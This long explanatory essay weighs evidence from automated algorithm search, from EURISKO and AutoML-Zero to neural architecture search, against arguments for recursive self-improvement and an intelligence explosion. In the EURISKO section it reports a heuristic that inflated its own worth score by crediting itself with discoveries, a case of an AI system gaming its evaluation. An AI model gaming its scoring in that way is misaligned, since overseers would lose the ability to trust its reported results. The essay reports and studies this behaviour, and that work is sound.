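# What the record of automated algorithm search implies for recursive self-improvement

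## What is searched for, and what a self-improvement loop would need

Automated algorithm search uses a computer program to find better ways of training other programs. The program proposes candidate learning algorithms, scores each one on a test and keeps the better ones, with little human choice in between. Researchers have run such searches since the 1980s, at first with simulated evolution and later with reinforcement learning, gradient descent and language models. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements make it better at producing the next improvements. If AI systems are to speed up their own development by finding better training methods, they will have to do the job these searches were built to do. The record of the searches should therefore offer some evidence on how recursive self-improvement would go, though people disagree about how much.

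### Learning algorithms and the search for them

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a trained model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition, in which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. The algorithm includes the model's architecture (the layout of the network), its update rule (how the model's internal numbers change after each example) and its schedule (for instance, how large those changes are early and late in training). Two teams with the same data and computers can end up with very different models if they make these choices differently.

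*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project, represents learning algorithms in about the barest form possible, as short programs with three functions. Setup prepares the memory. Predict turns an input into a guess. Learn uses the right answer to adjust the memory. For example, a program could guess the price of a house by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. After each sale, it would adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

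Any automated search for such a procedure has three parts, which Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) set out in *Neural Architecture Search* for searches over network layouts. The same division fits searches over update rules or whole algorithms. The search space is the set of candidates the search can express. The search strategy proposes the next candidate. The evaluator, which they call performance estimation, scores each candidate. Narrowing the space with prior knowledge about what tends to work makes the search easier, but it also brings in human bias that may shut out anything new. This trade-off recurs throughout the field. Real and colleagues add that somebody has to design the smaller space, which uses up some of the research time the search was meant to save.

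One cycle of AutoML-Zero shows how the parts work. The procedure and task come from Real and colleagues, but the programs in this example are made up. Each input is a list of eight random numbers, and the right answer is a weighted sum of them, with weights the candidate program is not given. Each candidate gets 1,000 training examples and 100 validation examples. The population in this example has five programs, while the real experiments generally used between 100 and 1,000.

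The cycle starts by deleting the oldest program. The search then draws three of the remaining four at random and compares their scores. Suppose that two of them output numbers far from the right answers and the third always guesses zero, which gives it the smallest error. That third program is nearly a learning algorithm. Its Predict function multiplies the inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. Its Learn function subtracts the guess from the right answer, scales the difference by 0.01, and multiplies it by the inputs, but the program never uses the result. All memory starts at zero, so the weights and every guess stay at zero.

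The search copies this program and makes one random change to the copy. A change can insert or remove an instruction, randomise a whole function, or alter one argument of an instruction. This time it happens to insert a line that adds the unused result to the weights. The evaluator runs the new program through the training examples, alternating Predict and Learn, and then through the validation examples with Predict alone. The error is now close to zero because the inserted line completes a working version of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The new program joins the population and will win most of the draws it enters.

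This search is blind, because it proposes random changes without using any knowledge of why a candidate works. The procedure could not detect that the parent was only one line short, and the parent's score was no higher for having its other lines nearly right. Real and colleagues report that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup> candidates. Purely random sampling makes too little progress when good candidates are that rare. Evolution does better, but their software still had to go through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second on each processor core. In language-model-guided search, by contrast, a language model writes the proposed changes, and a model trained on machine learning textbooks could probably supply the missing line at once.

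Testing at that speed is only possible on a proxy task, a small task used for scoring in place of the large one that matters. In AutoML-Zero the larger task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled pictures, and the proxies compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Relying on a proxy raises the question of transfer, which is whether a gain found on one task or scale persists on another. Real and colleagues checked their best algorithm on the full-size pictures and on three other image collections, and the gain held. All of these tasks are still very small by the standards of a modern language model.

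### Three things called self-improvement

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The argument does not require one program that rewrites its own code.

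Much of the confusion about the evidence comes from using the same word for three different things. The most modest is a search that improves some model, as in AutoML-Zero. Its image classifiers got better over the course of a run, but the procedure that proposed random changes stayed the same throughout. Researchers in the 1980s had looked for programs that improve themselves, and Real and colleagues state explicitly that AutoML-Zero drops that requirement. Pu and colleagues make a similar point about the fields of automated machine learning and meta-learning (training a system so that it becomes better at learning). Both revise how a model learns, but in their standard forms the rule that makes the revisions stays fixed.

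A search can also produce something used to train the next searcher. For example, a laboratory might find a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights, and use it to train the language model that will propose the next round of optimisers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes weak recursive loops of this general sort as arguably already operating, and includes architecture search, automated tuning and AI-assisted chip design among them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is a particularly clear example. Its search over moves produced better play, which was used to train the next network, and that network guided the next search. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go this way, but its underlying design, including its learning algorithm, stayed fixed.

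Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense is a loop in which each round makes the next more productive. Reusing a discovered algorithm does not guarantee this. A new optimiser might reduce the compute needed to train a language model without making the model better at inventing optimisers. Or the model might get better at inventing them, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next good one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes a related problem for systems that modify themselves, which is that the best current agent is not necessarily the one most capable of producing stronger descendants.

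Pu and colleagues illustrate their definition of recursive self-improvement with three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The first adds a standing instruction to run tests before submitting. The second changes the rule the agent uses to select examples for its own training. The third changes the procedure that revises such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules, and keeps the new procedure for later rounds. Only the third changes the mechanism of improvement, and they reserve the term for systems that revise and reuse that mechanism.

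Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a stricter test. Each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue over several generations. This test is more useful for judging whether progress would speed up, because a system could keep rewriting its improvement procedure without improving any faster. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that some existing systems improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

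### The condition for acceleration

A self-improvement loop sustains its pace only if each gain makes the next gain of the same proportion at least as quick to obtain. Progress accelerates if the next gain comes sooner and slows if it comes later, even if the first few rounds were impressive.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example in which a fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and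 a half. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if it gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

Eth and Davidson express this as a returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, doublings come at a steady pace if it is exactly one, and each doubling takes longer than the last if it is below one. Even with *r* at 0.7, they calculate that software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before slowing substantially, assuming the first doubling takes one month. Growth models express the same condition in equations, and much of the disagreement is about the value of *r*.

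In the toy example, the hardware never changes, so a quicker round also uses less computation. This doesn't always hold in real laboratories. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time while each comparable improvement takes more total work, because more people and machines are working on it. So if a company releases models faster and faster while buying more chips every year, the faster releases alone don't show that its models are improving themselves.

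The length of each round of self-improvement matters separately from its return. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and output doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on neutrons that arrive with a delay. Without these delayed neutrons, the same factor would have doubled output every tenth of a second. AI development also has delays, since training a new system can take months and a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once. Eth and Davidson treat these as the two major obstacles to a runaway loop, although they think there are plausible ways around both.

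### Four questions for the evidence

Four questions connect search experiments to the strong form of the loop.

| Question | An answer that counts for a strong loop | An answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the gains? | Searches repeatedly beat well-tuned human designs by a wide margin | The gains are small, or disappear when the human design gets equal tuning |
| Do they transfer to large models? | Gains found on proxy tasks hold at the scale of leading models | Gains shrink or reverse as models grow |
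| How do they grow with compute? | More computing power keeps buying gains of similar size at a similar price | Each further gain costs many times more than the last |
| Do they feed back into the search? | The improved system finds the next improvement with less work | The search is no more productive than before |

A common unit for the size of a gain is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Small gains are weaker evidence against a self-improvement loop if many of them can be combined, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most past progress in algorithmic efficiency to incremental changes that did combine. Gains also need to transfer to large models, because the AI systems that might carry out AI research are themselves large models. An improvement that works only on small image classifiers would not make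 those systems better.

Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic position in which most search problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so reinvesting the gains soon stops being worthwhile. This would limit a searcher that stays the same, but it is less decisive for one that improves between rounds, because both versions of the toy example above have diminishing returns and one still accelerates.

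Feedback bears most directly on recursive self-improvement and is the hardest to measure. A search that always proposes candidates in the same way cannot show feedback, so finding none there tells us little about other systems. A proper test would give the old system and its successor the same budget and have each search for a further improvement of comparable size. Measuring both against one fixed target score is not enough because, as Sunehag observes, a fixed level of performance can become easier to reach without the next improvement becoming any easier.

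Some people think the record of automated algorithm search is evidence against a self-improvement loop, because decades of searching have used a lot of resources and brought modest gains. Others think it is evidence for one, because searches have found algorithms that people had missed and have become more productive as their methods improved. Still others think it is the wrong comparison, because most of the record comes from blind search, while the systems now in question can read, reason and plan experiments.

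## Searches for learning rules built from simple operations, 1983 to 2021

EURISKO, the oldest well-known experiment in this record and one of the most ambitious, searched for new concepts and for better rules to search with. Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976 and built it at Stanford University. Most later researchers kept the search procedure fixed and asked the narrower question of whether a program could assemble a working learning algorithm from simple operations such as addition and multiplication.

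### EURISKO's search for better heuristics

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It did well at first, but its progress slowed, which Lenat blamed on its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. His remedy was to treat heuristics as another subject to explore. As Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983), the new program stored each heuristic as a record with named fields, as it did a mathematical operation or a ship's gun, so one heuristic could edit another. For example, a heuristic that recommended generalising any successful rule led EURISKO to replace an AND with an OR in an existing heuristic's conditions. The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against making that kind of change again.

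EURISKO's best-known result came from a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, so nobody could try the options systematically. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner. These rules narrowed the changes it tried next.

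The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all the other players entered fleets of about twenty large ships with one huge weapon each, and EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and a redesigned fleet won again in 1982. One heuristic from the first year, to choose nearly extreme values, helped EURISKO design a key ship for the second fleet.

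This is a rare case in which the products of a search made later searching more productive, but the loop was not automatic. Lenat reviewed the results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. He says that EURISKO mostly found loopholes in the game and little that would apply to real naval design. For example, under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough to run the ship.

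Results in other fields were mixed. In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand over 500 hours. Lenat judged 11 of these to be valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Whenever EURISKO modified its own control code, it introduced a bug. One new heuristic earned a worth score of 999, nearly the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put part of the code beyond the program's reach to prevent this kind of behavior. In a simulation of biological evolution, however, organisms hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics chose them. This is an early hint that results from blind search may not carry over to better-informed searches.

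Lenat attributed the difficulties to the language in which a program writes its candidates. AM edited short definitions written in the programming language LISP. For instance, its definition of a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave the definition of a list of lists, also a sensible concept. LISP suits mathematics so well that small edits often produced something meaningful, but this happened less and less as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

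Editing heuristics worked worse from the beginning, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long and almost any edit ruined them. Lenat split them into many small fields, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3 and made useful variants common again. EURISKO could propose some new fields itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Even so, Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that finding new heuristics was much harder than they had first realised. This suggests one way returns could diminish in a self-improvement loop. As designs get better, they tend to get longer and more intricate, so a random edit is less likely to improve them.

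The tournament wins are fairly well documented. Lenat cites a 1981 report in a Traveller magazine that lists the whole winning fleet, and *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, also describes the first win. It is much less certain how much Lenat contributed and how much his program did, since the evidence is his own account and he reports no run of the fleet search without the new heuristics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM, though he credited Lenat with being unusually willing to go back and explain the problems. EURISKO later became a standard example in arguments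 about an intelligence explosion, including those between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

### Evolving the method of evolution, and evolving one rule

EURISKO helped inspire Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). The thesis starts from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutating and recombining them, and applies the method to itself. The programs that produce new programs would also evolve, as would the programs that produce those, with no fixed top level. The search space is more open than EURISKO's, and the proposal is closer to recursive self-improvement in the strong sense.

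In slides from a talk thirty years later, Schmidhuber (2017) calls the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. According to the thesis's abstract, he built a simple language that could extend itself and put it under pressure to organise itself, but the results contained no concrete case of self-reference. He concluded that the computers of the time were clearly too weak. The thesis therefore gives a design for recursive self-improvement but no evidence of how well one would work. The failed experiments are not much evidence against the idea, since he expected it to need far more computing power.

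In *The Evolution of Learning*, David Chalmers (1990) tried a much smaller search that he could measure. He used neural networks with a single layer of connections and searched for the rule that adjusts their weights. A rule could use four quantities: the weight itself, the input it multiplies, the network's output and the right answer. The change in the weight was a weighted sum of these four and their six pairwise products, times an overall scale. Eleven numbers therefore specified a rule, and Chalmers encoded them in a string of 35 bits, which allows about 34 billion strings.

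Each run began with 40 random strings. To score a rule, Chalmers created new networks with random weights, used the rule to train each one on one of 20 small tasks, and measured their accuracy after training. A score of 50% meant no learning. Higher-scoring strings left more copies, which exchanged segments and occasionally mutated. This continued for 1,000 generations, so a run involved at most 40,000 evaluations.

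The best rules from ten runs scored 92.3% on average. Two of the ten were versions of the delta rule, a standard method from around 1960 that changes each weight in proportion to *a*(*t* − *o*), where *a* is the input, *t* the right answer and *o* the output. Two others were close variants, one of them proportional to (*a* − 0.5)(*t* − *o*). Chalmers found the delta rule itself in perhaps 20% of all runs with similar settings.

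Chalmers also tested the rules from the same ten runs on ten tasks that had played no part in the search. They scored 91.9%, almost as well as on the original 20. When he evolved rules on a single task, however, they scored about 90% on that task and only 53% on new ones, barely above chance. Evolving rules on about ten tasks removed most of this difference. The variety of the evaluator's tests therefore strongly affects whether a discovered rule transfers, at least in a search space this small.

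Chalmers acknowledged that he had helped the search, writing that it was not entirely a coincidence that his encoding allowed the delta rule. He expected backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers, to be harder to reach, because it would need either a very complicated encoding or a simple one rigged to include the answer. He thought this problem would be worst in the case he considered most interesting, when nobody knew what a good algorithm looked like. This is the best documented of the early experiments, because he gives the full encoding, the settings and the result of each of the ten runs.

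Genetic programming can search over the form of a formula as well as its numbers. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier had previously tuned the parameters of a learning rule whose form they fixed in advance. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994), they used genetic programming to find better rules, the best of which outperformed backpropagation on a particular set of tasks. According to a note in the paper's bibliography entry, that rule resembled backpropagation with one term, a derivative, cubed.

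This result was less impressive than it sounds, as Radi and Poli later explained in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*. The search could use only three quantities, which were exactly the ingredients of backpropagation, and Bengio and colleagues had tested the new rule only on a very specific problem. Radi and Poli allowed more ingredients and looked for rules to train networks whose units output only 0 or 1, which backpropagation cannot train. Their best rule succeeded in all 20 attempts on each of five small problems. However, they still gave the search an error signal passed back from the layer above, which is much of what makes backpropagation work, and they left open whether the rule was general.

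### AutoML-Zero: from empty programs to a neural network

Real and colleagues returned to the problem about thirty years after Chalmers, with far more computing power and a much less restrictive search space. Chalmers had fixed the network and searched for its update rule, while their system, AutoML-Zero, searches for both. Each instruction in its Setup, Predict and Learn functions applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices in a small memory. They chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning, so the search could find gradient descent only by building it from these operations.

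Each cycle of the search deletes the oldest program, not the worst, so no program can stay in the population because of one lucky score. A line of programs survives only if its copies keep scoring well.

The first test was whether the search could rediscover a known algorithm. Real and colleagues generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks that had random weights, then searched for programs that reproduced the teachers' answers. For this test they allowed only the operations that such a network needs, and fixed the length of each function to match a known solution. With a single teacher, the search produced a program with the teacher's weights written directly into it. With many teachers, such as 100, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and the search produced a program that learned the weights. Chalmers had seen the same contrast when he varied the number of tasks.

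The program's Setup function fills both layers with small random weights, **W** for the first and **v** for the second, and sets the learning rate to 4.1. Its Predict function multiplies the inputs **x** by **W** and replaces any negative results with zero, which gives the activity of the hidden units, **h**. It then multiplies **h** by **v** and sums the results to get a guess.

Learn subtracts the guess from the right answer to get the error, *e*. It also makes a list, **g**, with a 1 for each hidden unit whose result was positive and a 0 for each that was negative. It then makes two changes:

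- Each first-layer weight changes by 4.1 × *e* × *g* × *v* × *x*, where *g* and *v* belong to the hidden unit that the weight feeds and *x* is the input it multiplies.
- Each second-layer weight changes by 4.1 × *e* × *g*.

The first change is textbook backpropagation. The error passes back through the second layer's weights and reaches only the hidden units that were active. The second change is an approximation because it uses *g*, which records only whether a unit was active, instead of *h*, the amount of activity, which proper gradient descent would use. The approximation still moves the weights in a useful direction, and the evaluator rewards small errors regardless of how a program achieves them.

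### Results on small images

Real and colleagues then removed the restrictions on length and allowed nearly the full list of operations. Each new task was to tell apart two of the ten classes of pictures in CIFAR-10. The search used 36 of the 45 possible pairs, and Real and colleagues kept the other nine to compare the finished programs. The search ran on 10,000 worker processes, and runs generally took five days. Some processes worked on handwritten digits to keep the population diverse.

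Each of 20 experiments produced one candidate algorithm, and 13 of these beat a two-layer network designed by hand. Real and colleagues took the best one, tuned its constants and tested it on full-size pictures. They gave the hand-designed models the same total computing power for tuning as the evolved algorithm had used for discovery and tuning together. This matters because weakly tuned baselines make many published gains look larger than they are. The test accuracies on pairs of classes were:

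| Image collection | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Reduced-size ImageNet | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved algorithm made about 10% fewer errors than the two-layer network. The difference of 1.84 percentage points is small but much larger than the variation between random seeds, which was under 0.2 points for both.

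The winning program combines several techniques that people had already invented. It adds random noise to one copy of the input, subtracts the same noise from another, and multiplies the two copies together through a matrix of weights. It scales each gradient to a fixed length. For its final predictions, it uses the sum of all the weights it had during training, which for classification is equivalent to averaging them.

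It achieves this last effect by switching to the summed weights at the end of Predict and switching back at the start of Learn. The two functions alternate during training, so the switch has no effect, but only Predict runs during validation, so the summed weights stay in place. A human programmer would probably have written a separate step for this, but the search space didn't allow one.

### Did the techniques suit the task?

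A search might produce familiar techniques by luck, so Real and colleagues ran controlled comparisons. They started each search from the two-layer network that the earlier search had rediscovered, changed one feature of the task, and repeated the search 30 times.

When programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 searches added random noise inside the network, a known way to stop a model from memorising its data, but none did with 800 examples. When programs made only 10 passes through 800 examples, all 30 searches produced learning-rate decay, in which the adjustments get smaller as training proceeds. With 100 passes, only 3 did. When the task used all ten classes at once, 24 of 30 searches made the learning rate depend on the average of the weights, compared with none in the control. Real and colleagues don't know why this helps.

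These are among the most convincing results in the early record, because the controls show that the search responded to what each task required. An algorithm from one search also became the starting point for others, a mild form of reuse that saved time but did not improve the search method itself.

### What people still had to do

The algorithms found by the search needed manual work before they could be used on new tasks. Moving a learning algorithm to a new task usually means adjusting settings such as the learning rate, but in an evolved program these settings are unlabeled, and some were not even constants. For instance, a program might calculate its learning rate by multiplying a vector by itself, because the result happened to be a good value on the search tasks. The same calculation could give a bad value on another task. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by reading the code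 and replace them with constants they could tune, which they describe as time-consuming.

Working out why the programs succeeded took more effort. After software removed redundant instructions, the team looked for pieces of code that had appeared independently in several searches. They deleted these from the evolved programs to see if accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see if it rose. This analysis would count as research labour in any estimate of how much the search had automated.

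The search space also excluded much of modern machine learning. Programs handled one example at a time, so the search could not discover batch normalisation, which adjusts a network's activity using statistics from a group of examples. Programs also could not express convolution, which lets image models detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture. They had no loops or function calls, so the search had to discover each layer of a multi-layer program separately. In a July 2020 summary, Real and colleagues called the work preliminary and said they had yet to evolve any fundamentally new algorithm.

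### Losses for reinforcement learning

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied the same kind of evolution to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They searched only for the loss function, the quantity the agent is trained to minimize. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations. The operations included basic mathematics, as in AutoML-Zero, and whole neural networks as ready-made parts.

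The larger parts made sense because testing each candidate took far more computation. To score a loss function, the search had to train an agent with it from scratch. The search ran on 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 programs, roughly one per processor-hour. AutoML-Zero could evaluate that many in 2 to 10 seconds on a single processor core. To save time, the search first tested each program on the task of balancing a pole on a cart and discarded those that did badly.

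Starting from random programs, the search rediscovered a standard loss from temporal-difference learning. In this method, the agent estimates the total future reward that each action will bring. It compares this estimate with a target, which is the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the best next action. The loss is the square of the difference. The search found this formula when it trained agents on two tasks. With only the pole-balancing task, it found a version without the discount, which was good enough for that task but less likely to work on others.

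Co-Reyes and colleagues also started searches from DQN, a well-known algorithm that uses this loss. Final training performance was 40% higher than when they started from random programs. One of the new losses, DQNReg, is remarkably simple:

*L* = δ<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × *Q*

The extra term in DQNReg lowers its estimates of future rewards by penalising high ones. DQN tends to overestimate these rewards, partly because its target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. DQNReg matched or beat both DQN and an improved version of DQN on almost all the small tasks.

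Co-Reyes and colleagues searched using only simple tasks without images, then tested DQNReg on four Atari games. It scored higher than all three human-designed algorithms in the comparison, beating the best of them by between about 6% (Boxing) and 48% (Road Runner). The test tasks differed more from the search tasks than in AutoML-Zero, so the result counts in favour of transfer. But the evidence is thin because four games are a small sample and the other algorithms' scores came from earlier papers, not from new runs under the same conditions.

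DQNReg also resembles two methods other researchers published in 2020, which adjust the same estimates in different ways. The search had therefore gone beyond rediscovering a decades-old rule and reached an area that human researchers were exploring at the time. But it covered only algorithms close to DQN, for problems with a fixed list of possible actions.

### From small experiments to modern models

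It is not clear that anyone has since carried a search from basic operations up to the scale of modern models. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) added a method to AutoML-Zero for recognising programs that do the same thing in different ways, so the search need not test them twice. It kept the original search space and again scored programs on small classification datasets. A faster search may find good programs sooner, but it cannot find convolution or batch normalisation in a space that excludes them.

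Small experiments are good at showing that a search can get from a given starting point to a working algorithm with a realistic amount of computing power. Before these experiments, someone could reasonably have argued that backpropagation was too intricate to arise from random edits. AutoML-Zero refutes that for one restricted search space. However, researchers looking for a known algorithm can make sure beforehand that the space contains it. When they look for something better than current methods, they don't know whether the space contains it.

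The evolved image classifier beat a well-tuned two-layer network by 1.84 points, but practical image models had used convolution for years and were far more accurate. The gain therefore does not show how much the search could improve a strong model. The lack of fundamentally new algorithms is also weak evidence that automated search cannot produce them, because the search spaces left out many of the parts that modern researchers combine.

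The computation needed to test each candidate is a more general obstacle. Co-Reyes and colleagues could run 20,000 evaluations because each took about an hour on one processor. Nobody could do 20,000 full training runs of a large language model. Blind search on modern systems therefore has to rely on proxy tasks, or start from designs that already work and search only their variations.

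## Neural architecture search: controlled comparisons and decline

Whereas AutoML-Zero had to build each layer of a network from arithmetic, a neural architecture search (NAS) program chooses among parts that already work, such as convolutions, and decides how to connect them. A standard method then trains the resulting network. Good candidates are so common in these search spaces that a search can succeed after testing a few thousand. Several research groups have measured how much the search itself contributed, which makes NAS one of the best-checked parts of the record.

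### A network that proposes networks

The modern wave of this research began at Google Brain with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They used a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of larger ones, one choice at a time. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters, and which earlier layers supplied the input. Another program then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The controller's reward was the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes.

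The search then adjusts the controller's weights in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*

where *R* is the reward, *b* is a running average from earlier networks, and *P* is the probability the controller gave to the choices it made. The gradient, ∇, is the direction that would make those choices more likely. If a network beats the recent average, its choices become more probable, and if it falls short they become less so. The controller therefore gets better at proposing networks during a run. But the rule that updates it stays fixed, and the networks it finds play no part in designing later ones.

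Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Later surveys give the duration as either two weeks (White and colleagues, *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers*, 2023) or 28 days (*AutoML*, 2019), so the total was somewhere between 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

The final network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.74% for a human-designed network with a similar layout and 3.46% for the best human design. People did some of the work of reaching 3.65%. The search produced a network with an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le lowered by adding 40 filters to every layer, making the network about five times larger. They had also decided where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through the network.

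For the task of predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, the search designed a new recurrent cell, the unit that carries information from one word to the next. A model using this cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best previous model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In a control experiment, the controller found better cells than random search did.

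By 2017 the LSTM, a human-designed cell from the 1990s, had overtaken the searched cell, reaching 57.3 with better methods to stop it memorising the training text. Nobody seems to have applied those methods to the searched cell, so we can't tell from this comparison which cell is better. But it does show that better training improved results more than the search did.

### A thousandfold fall in cost

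Researchers next searched for a small block of layers, called a cell, and stacked copies of it to make a full network. In *Learning transferable architectures for scalable image recognition*, Zoph and colleagues (2017) searched on CIFAR-10 and reused the resulting cell, NASNet, on larger images. This cut the search from four weeks to four days. AmoebaNet, a Google project that used evolution to search a similar space, took 3,150 GPU-days.

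Most of that computation went into training networks, measuring them once and throwing their weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids this. ENAS builds one large network that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections, so candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. It alternates between training these shared weights and training the controller, using the current shared weights to score candidates. At the end, it trains only the best candidate from scratch. A search took under 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time the original method used.

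Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. At each connection, their network computes all the possible operations at once and adds up the outputs:

*output*(*x*) = Σ *p*<sub>o</sub> × *o*(*x*)

Here *o* is an operation, such as a convolution, and *p*<sub>o</sub> is its share of the mixture. The shares are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them. The method alternates between improving the network's weights on training data and the shares on validation data, then keeps the operations with the largest shares. The search took a few GPU-days.

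Later searches needed far less compute, but the networks they found were not much better. NASNet's error on CIFAR-10 was 2.65%, compared with 2.89% for the later ENAS and 2.76% for DARTS.

### Comparisons with random choice

A useful search should produce better results than random choice from the same space. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, distinguish two such baselines: random sampling, which draws one network and returns it, and random search, which draws many, tests them and returns the best. Early NAS papers often used neither, or used very weak versions. Pham and colleagues tested a single random network, and Liu and colleagues chose the best of 8 random networks on the language task and the best of 24 on images.

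Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS. They trained many random networks briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this until few were left. They could then test more than 300 networks on the language task and 700 on images. They also tried random search with shared weights. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

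| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, as rerun by Liu and colleagues | 6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The ENAS figure is for its best network, and the others are averages. DARTS had a small lead on images. On the language task, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS at 55.7, but a second run with different random seeds reached only 56.5. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

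*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) ran each search ten times and compared it with random sampling, the weaker baseline. On the language task, random networks averaged a perplexity of 60.1, ENAS 59.9 and DARTS 60.6. A third method, NAO, which trains a model to predict how well a network will perform, averaged 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three searches beat random sampling by less than half a percentage point.

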